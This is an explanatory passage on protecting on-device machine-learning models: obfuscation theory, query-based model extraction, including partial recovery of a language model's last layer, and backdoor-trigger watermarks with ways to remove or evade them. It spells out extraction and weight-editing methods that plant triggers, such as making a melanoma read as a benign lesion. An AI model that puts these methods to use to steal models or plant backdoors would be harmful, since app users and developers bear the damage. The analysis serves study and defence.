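However, the proof concerns programs built to defeat obfuscators, and the paper calls the counterexample "somewhat contrived". An image filter doesn't normally contain a test for its own code. A vendor can't truthfully claim to turn every program into a black box, but the theorem doesn't settle whether a particular model can be hidden.

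### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues suggested a more modest goal, now called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator achieves iO if, for any two programs of the same size that give the same answer to every input, nobody who sees its output can efficiently tell which of the two it started from. For example, one program might calculate (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1, with padding to make the sizes match.

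This doesn't promise to hide any particular secret, but it is still useful. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, which leaks no more than any other program of similar size that gives the same answers. If some version of the photo filter hides its training well, the iO version does too, but iO can't hide what every version gives away.

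Early constructions of iO relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, presented at a conference in 2021, instead used four assumptions that cryptographers already relied on elsewhere:

- Learning with Errors: it is hard to recover a secret from many equations that each contain a small error.
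- Learning Parity with Noise, in a version for large numbers: the same is true if most equations are exact and a few are wrong by a random amount.
- SXDH: a standard problem about secret exponents stays hard in two mathematical groups linked by a special map.
- Simple random generators exist: a function can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

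If all four hold in a sufficiently strong form, iO exists for every circuit of practical size. In theory, that includes the photo filter.

Indistinguishability obfuscation takes too much time and storage to be practical. Schneier, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the result "not even remotely close to being practical" when it appeared, and implementations haven't changed that. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 bits of input can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so all its outputs would fit in a short table. By comparison, SafetyCore's image model takes about 1.2 million bits of input, at 8 bits per colour value.

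Much of the computation in recent iO designs comes from repeating a slow encryption step for every input bit. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace that step with matrix multiplication. They estimate that this makes that part of the work at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, though the figure mostly reflects how slow the earlier method was. Another step now takes nearly all the time, and they still describe iO as "far from practical". Their security argument also relies on newer assumptions than those of Jain and colleagues.

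The working software is also incomplete. According to *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025), the software encrypted only a built-in key instead of the whole circuit and supported only some of the necessary operations. The goal in the 2026 roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO* is to support programs with at least 64 input bits.

Nobody has proved that iO must have this much overhead. Lu, Mazor and colleagues show in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that, under a standard assumption, an efficient method must add at least on the order of s / log s gates to a circuit of s gates. That minimum is smaller than the original circuit, so a method with far less overhead may exist.

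### Recovering a model from three answers

Perfect obfuscation would still allow query-based extraction, which is building a copy of a model from its answers alone. A virtual black box only has to hide what someone couldn't learn by querying the model, so extraction isn't a leak under that definition.

Suppose the photo app decides whether to offer sharpening from two measurements, x₁ for blur and x₂ for brightness. It uses a logistic model, which adds up weighted inputs and squeezes the total into a probability:

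z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The attacker doesn't know w₁, w₂ or b, but can undo the squeezing, since z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Three queries are enough:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | z | What z equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b |

So b = 0.5, w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The table rounds the probabilities to four places, but with unrounded values the recovery is exact. Recovering a model with n inputs this way takes n + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of equation-solving against commercial prediction services in 2016.

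Barak and colleagues observe that if users can learn a function exactly from queries, it is trivial to obfuscate by publishing the learned program. The developer could therefore ship this model in plain text and still meet the definition of perfect obfuscation, because users could learn everything in the text from the model's answers.

Returning less information makes extraction harder. If the app returns only "sharpen" or "don't sharpen", the attacker has to search for the inputs at which the output changes. They can still find the dividing line, but not the scale of the weights, because doubling w₁, w₂ and b leaves every output the same.

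### Larger networks and language models

A ReLU network's output follows a linear formula until a number inside the network crosses zero, where the slope changes. By querying the model, an attacker can find these bends and compare the slopes on either side to work out the weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov did this in 2020 to a network of 100,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, using about 3 million queries (2²¹·⁵) and less than an hour. Their copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ (about 0.00000003) on any input.

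That attack needs very precise outputs. A quantized phone model may return a score with only 256 possible values, which would hide many of the bends.

This kind of calculation has recovered only part of a large language model. At each step, a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Its last layer calculates all these scores from a much shorter list of numbers. If that list has 2,048 numbers, the full lists of scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, however many the attacker collects. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to find the length of the internal list in two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For under $20 in queries, they also recovered the last layer's weights, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the scores, but they did not recover the other layers.

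Most attackers would settle for a copy that behaves similarly, which they can make by sending the model many inputs and training a new model on its answers. *THEMIS* tested three such methods on image classifiers. With the paper's preferred way of marking models, every copy's accuracy was within 2.6 percentage points of the original's. The paper doesn't report how many queries this took. It also doesn't report fidelity, which is how often the copy and the original give the same answer. Accuracy is not a substitute, because two classifiers can both be 85% accurate and still make different mistakes.

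### Queries with nobody watching

A company that runs its model on a server can make extraction slow and easy to notice. It can charge for each query, limit how much each account can use the model, round the scores and look for unusual patterns in its logs. After the 2024 attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make such attacks harder.

None of this works for a model on the attacker's own phone. If extraction takes 3 million queries and a server allows 1,000 a day, an attacker with one account would need more than eight years. With a local model that answers in 20 milliseconds, the attacker would finish in less than 17 hours, and the developer would receive no log or payment. The attacker can also insert code that records the model's exact scores before the app turns them into a label.

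Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Cao and colleagues that collects model inputs and outputs from Android apps in this way, trains substitute models on them, and uses the substitutes to create images that fool the original models.

Query-based extraction matters mainly for models that are hard to copy, such as one that runs entirely inside a TEE, because an attacker who can copy the model file doesn't need it. The developer could limit how much the model's outputs reveal by having the protected code return only a final decision and restricting how often the app can request one.

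### Marking a model to recognise it later

A developer who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A watermark is a hidden pattern or behaviour put into a model so that its owner can recognise a copy. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, which the owner can check only with access to the suspect's model file. Others are backdoors like those described earlier, except that the owner chooses the trigger. The owner sends the suspect model pictures containing the secret trigger and counts how often it gives the chosen wrong answer. This test works even if the thief has encrypted the model file.

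Owners usually add such a mark during training. Many app developers don't know how to do this, and a phone model can't be trained further in its shipped form. The tool in *THEMIS* therefore lets an app store mark models in apps that developers have already submitted.

The tool first extracts the model from the app. Phone frameworks treat the model file as read-only, but the TFLite format is publicly documented, so the tool can load all the file's contents into editable objects and save them as a working model. It then changes the weights, puts the marked model back and rebuilds the app.

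To change the weights without training, it runs trigger pictures through the model once and records what enters and leaves the last layer. If T holds the inputs to that layer, W its weights and b its fixed offsets, the scores are S = TW + b. Suppose a marked picture of a 20-euro note scores 9 for "20 euros" and 2 for "50 euros". The tool swaps the two scores to get the desired scores S′, then calculates new weights:

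W′ = T⁺(S′ − b)

T⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of T, which gives the best available fit when no weights produce S′ exactly.

The tool needs suitable pictures, and a model without a label file doesn't show what its categories are. In that case, the tool takes random images from a public collection of AI-generated pictures and lets the model label them. It then builds artificial examples from the patterns that pictures with the same label share. The paper tested this on three kinds of network and four sets of images:

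| Pictures available to the tool | Triggers that worked | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The full training set | 92.6% to 98.8% | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| A tenth of it | 86.6% to 95.0% | 1.9 to 6.7 |
| None, and no labels | 80.1% to 89.6% | 3.5 to 12.8 |

The largest loss was 12.76 points, for a traffic sign classifier that fell from 88.06% to 75.30%. Few developers would accept that loss for evidence they might never need.

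The tool also marked 327 of 403 Android apps (81%). It failed on the others because they resisted repackaging or decrypted their models in unfamiliar ways. An app counted as a success if it kept running and responded to the trigger, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the marked models remained. One of the successes was a skin cancer app with no label data, and the tool damages models most when label data is missing.

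This kind of watermark is also a backdoor. In the paper's examples, the trigger made the skin cancer app label a melanoma as a vascular lesion and another app read a stop sign as "go straight". If the trigger leaked, anyone could use it against the app's users.

### How likely a chance match is

An innocent model will sometimes give the agreed wrong answer by accident. Suppose this happens with probability 0.1 for each trigger picture, the owner tests 20 pictures, and the suspect matches on at least 10. If the matches are independent, the probability of this happening by chance is

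P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k pictures match. The probability of exactly 10 matches is 184,756 × 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 6.4 in a million. Adding the terms for 11 to 20 matches brings the total to about 7.2 in a million.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the trigger pictures often resemble one another. If every picture is a truck with the same small square in the corner, a model that misclassifies one as the target category may well misclassify them all. In the extreme case, where the 20 answers always agree, the chance of a false match is 0.1, about 14,000 times the calculated figure. Testing the same pictures on many unrelated models would show how strongly the answers are correlated.

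More comparisons also produce more false matches. An app store that checked 100,000 models against 1,000 watermarks would make 100 million comparisons and could expect about 700 false matches, even if the answers were independent. Requiring 20 matches out of 40 pictures would reduce the chance of a false match to about 2 in 10 billion per comparison, so the store would probably see none.

*THEMIS* uses a lower threshold of 40%, chosen after tests on 100 marked and 100 unmarked models. With 20 pictures, that means 8 matches, which an unmarked model would reach about 4 times in 10,000 under the same assumptions. The unmarked models stayed well below the threshold, but 100 models are too few to show that the error rate is very low. A method that wrongly flagged 3% of unmarked models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 100.

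### Removing or hiding the mark

*THEMIS* reports that its marks survived query-based extraction. With its preferred method, the trigger still worked on 83% to 94% of pictures in tests on the copies. This is surprising because a copy trained only on ordinary pictures wouldn't normally learn the trigger, and the paper doesn't explain why these copies did.

The paper didn't test fine-tuning (further training) or pruning (deleting unimportant weights), because phone models can't be trained in their shipped form. That reason is weak because the converter built by Zhou and colleagues can make most of them trainable again. A thief could then train the copy on correctly labelled pictures until the trigger stopped working. A thief who wanted different categories would replace the last layer anyway, which would remove the weights that carry the mark.

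A thief can also leave the mark in place but keep the owner from detecting it. Huang and colleagues warn that encryption, format conversion, or code that changes the inputs and outputs can disrupt the check. For example, converting the model to lower precision could shift its scores enough to weaken a trigger. The thief's app might blur each picture slightly, which could destroy a small trigger, or reject unusual-looking pictures. It could also merge several categories into one, so the agreed wrong answer never appears.

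A thief's easiest way to avoid being traced may be to use an older version of the app. If the store marked only the latest version, the thief can copy an earlier, unmarked one, or compare the two files to see which weights changed.

The paper acknowledges that somebody could use its tool to attack watermarks and proposes letting only app stores use the tool. But it also links to the tool's public source code. It argues that adding a second watermark wouldn't fully erase the first, but it cites another study for this and doesn't test it.

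### What a match proves about ownership

A strong match is good evidence that the suspect model came from the marked one, but it doesn't show who made the model first. A thief could add a second mark to the stolen copy, and both parties could then demonstrate a working trigger. The real owner may be able to settle the dispute by producing an earlier version without the thief's mark.

A dishonest owner could also search a rival's model for pictures it happens to get wrong and later present them as secret triggers. To rule this out, owners should register a hash of the triggers and expected answers with a trusted party before they accuse anyone. An app store that adds the marks itself could keep this record.

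Copying also doesn't always break the law or a licence. Many models that run on phones are free for anyone to use, including most of those Huang, Hu and Chen found in Android apps in 2021. If a store marks one of these inside a developer's app, a match may prove that a rival copied the file from that app, but not that the developer owned it. Two companies may also have licensed the same marked model from one supplier. The owner still needs training records, contracts or dated files to show that the rival had no right to use the model.
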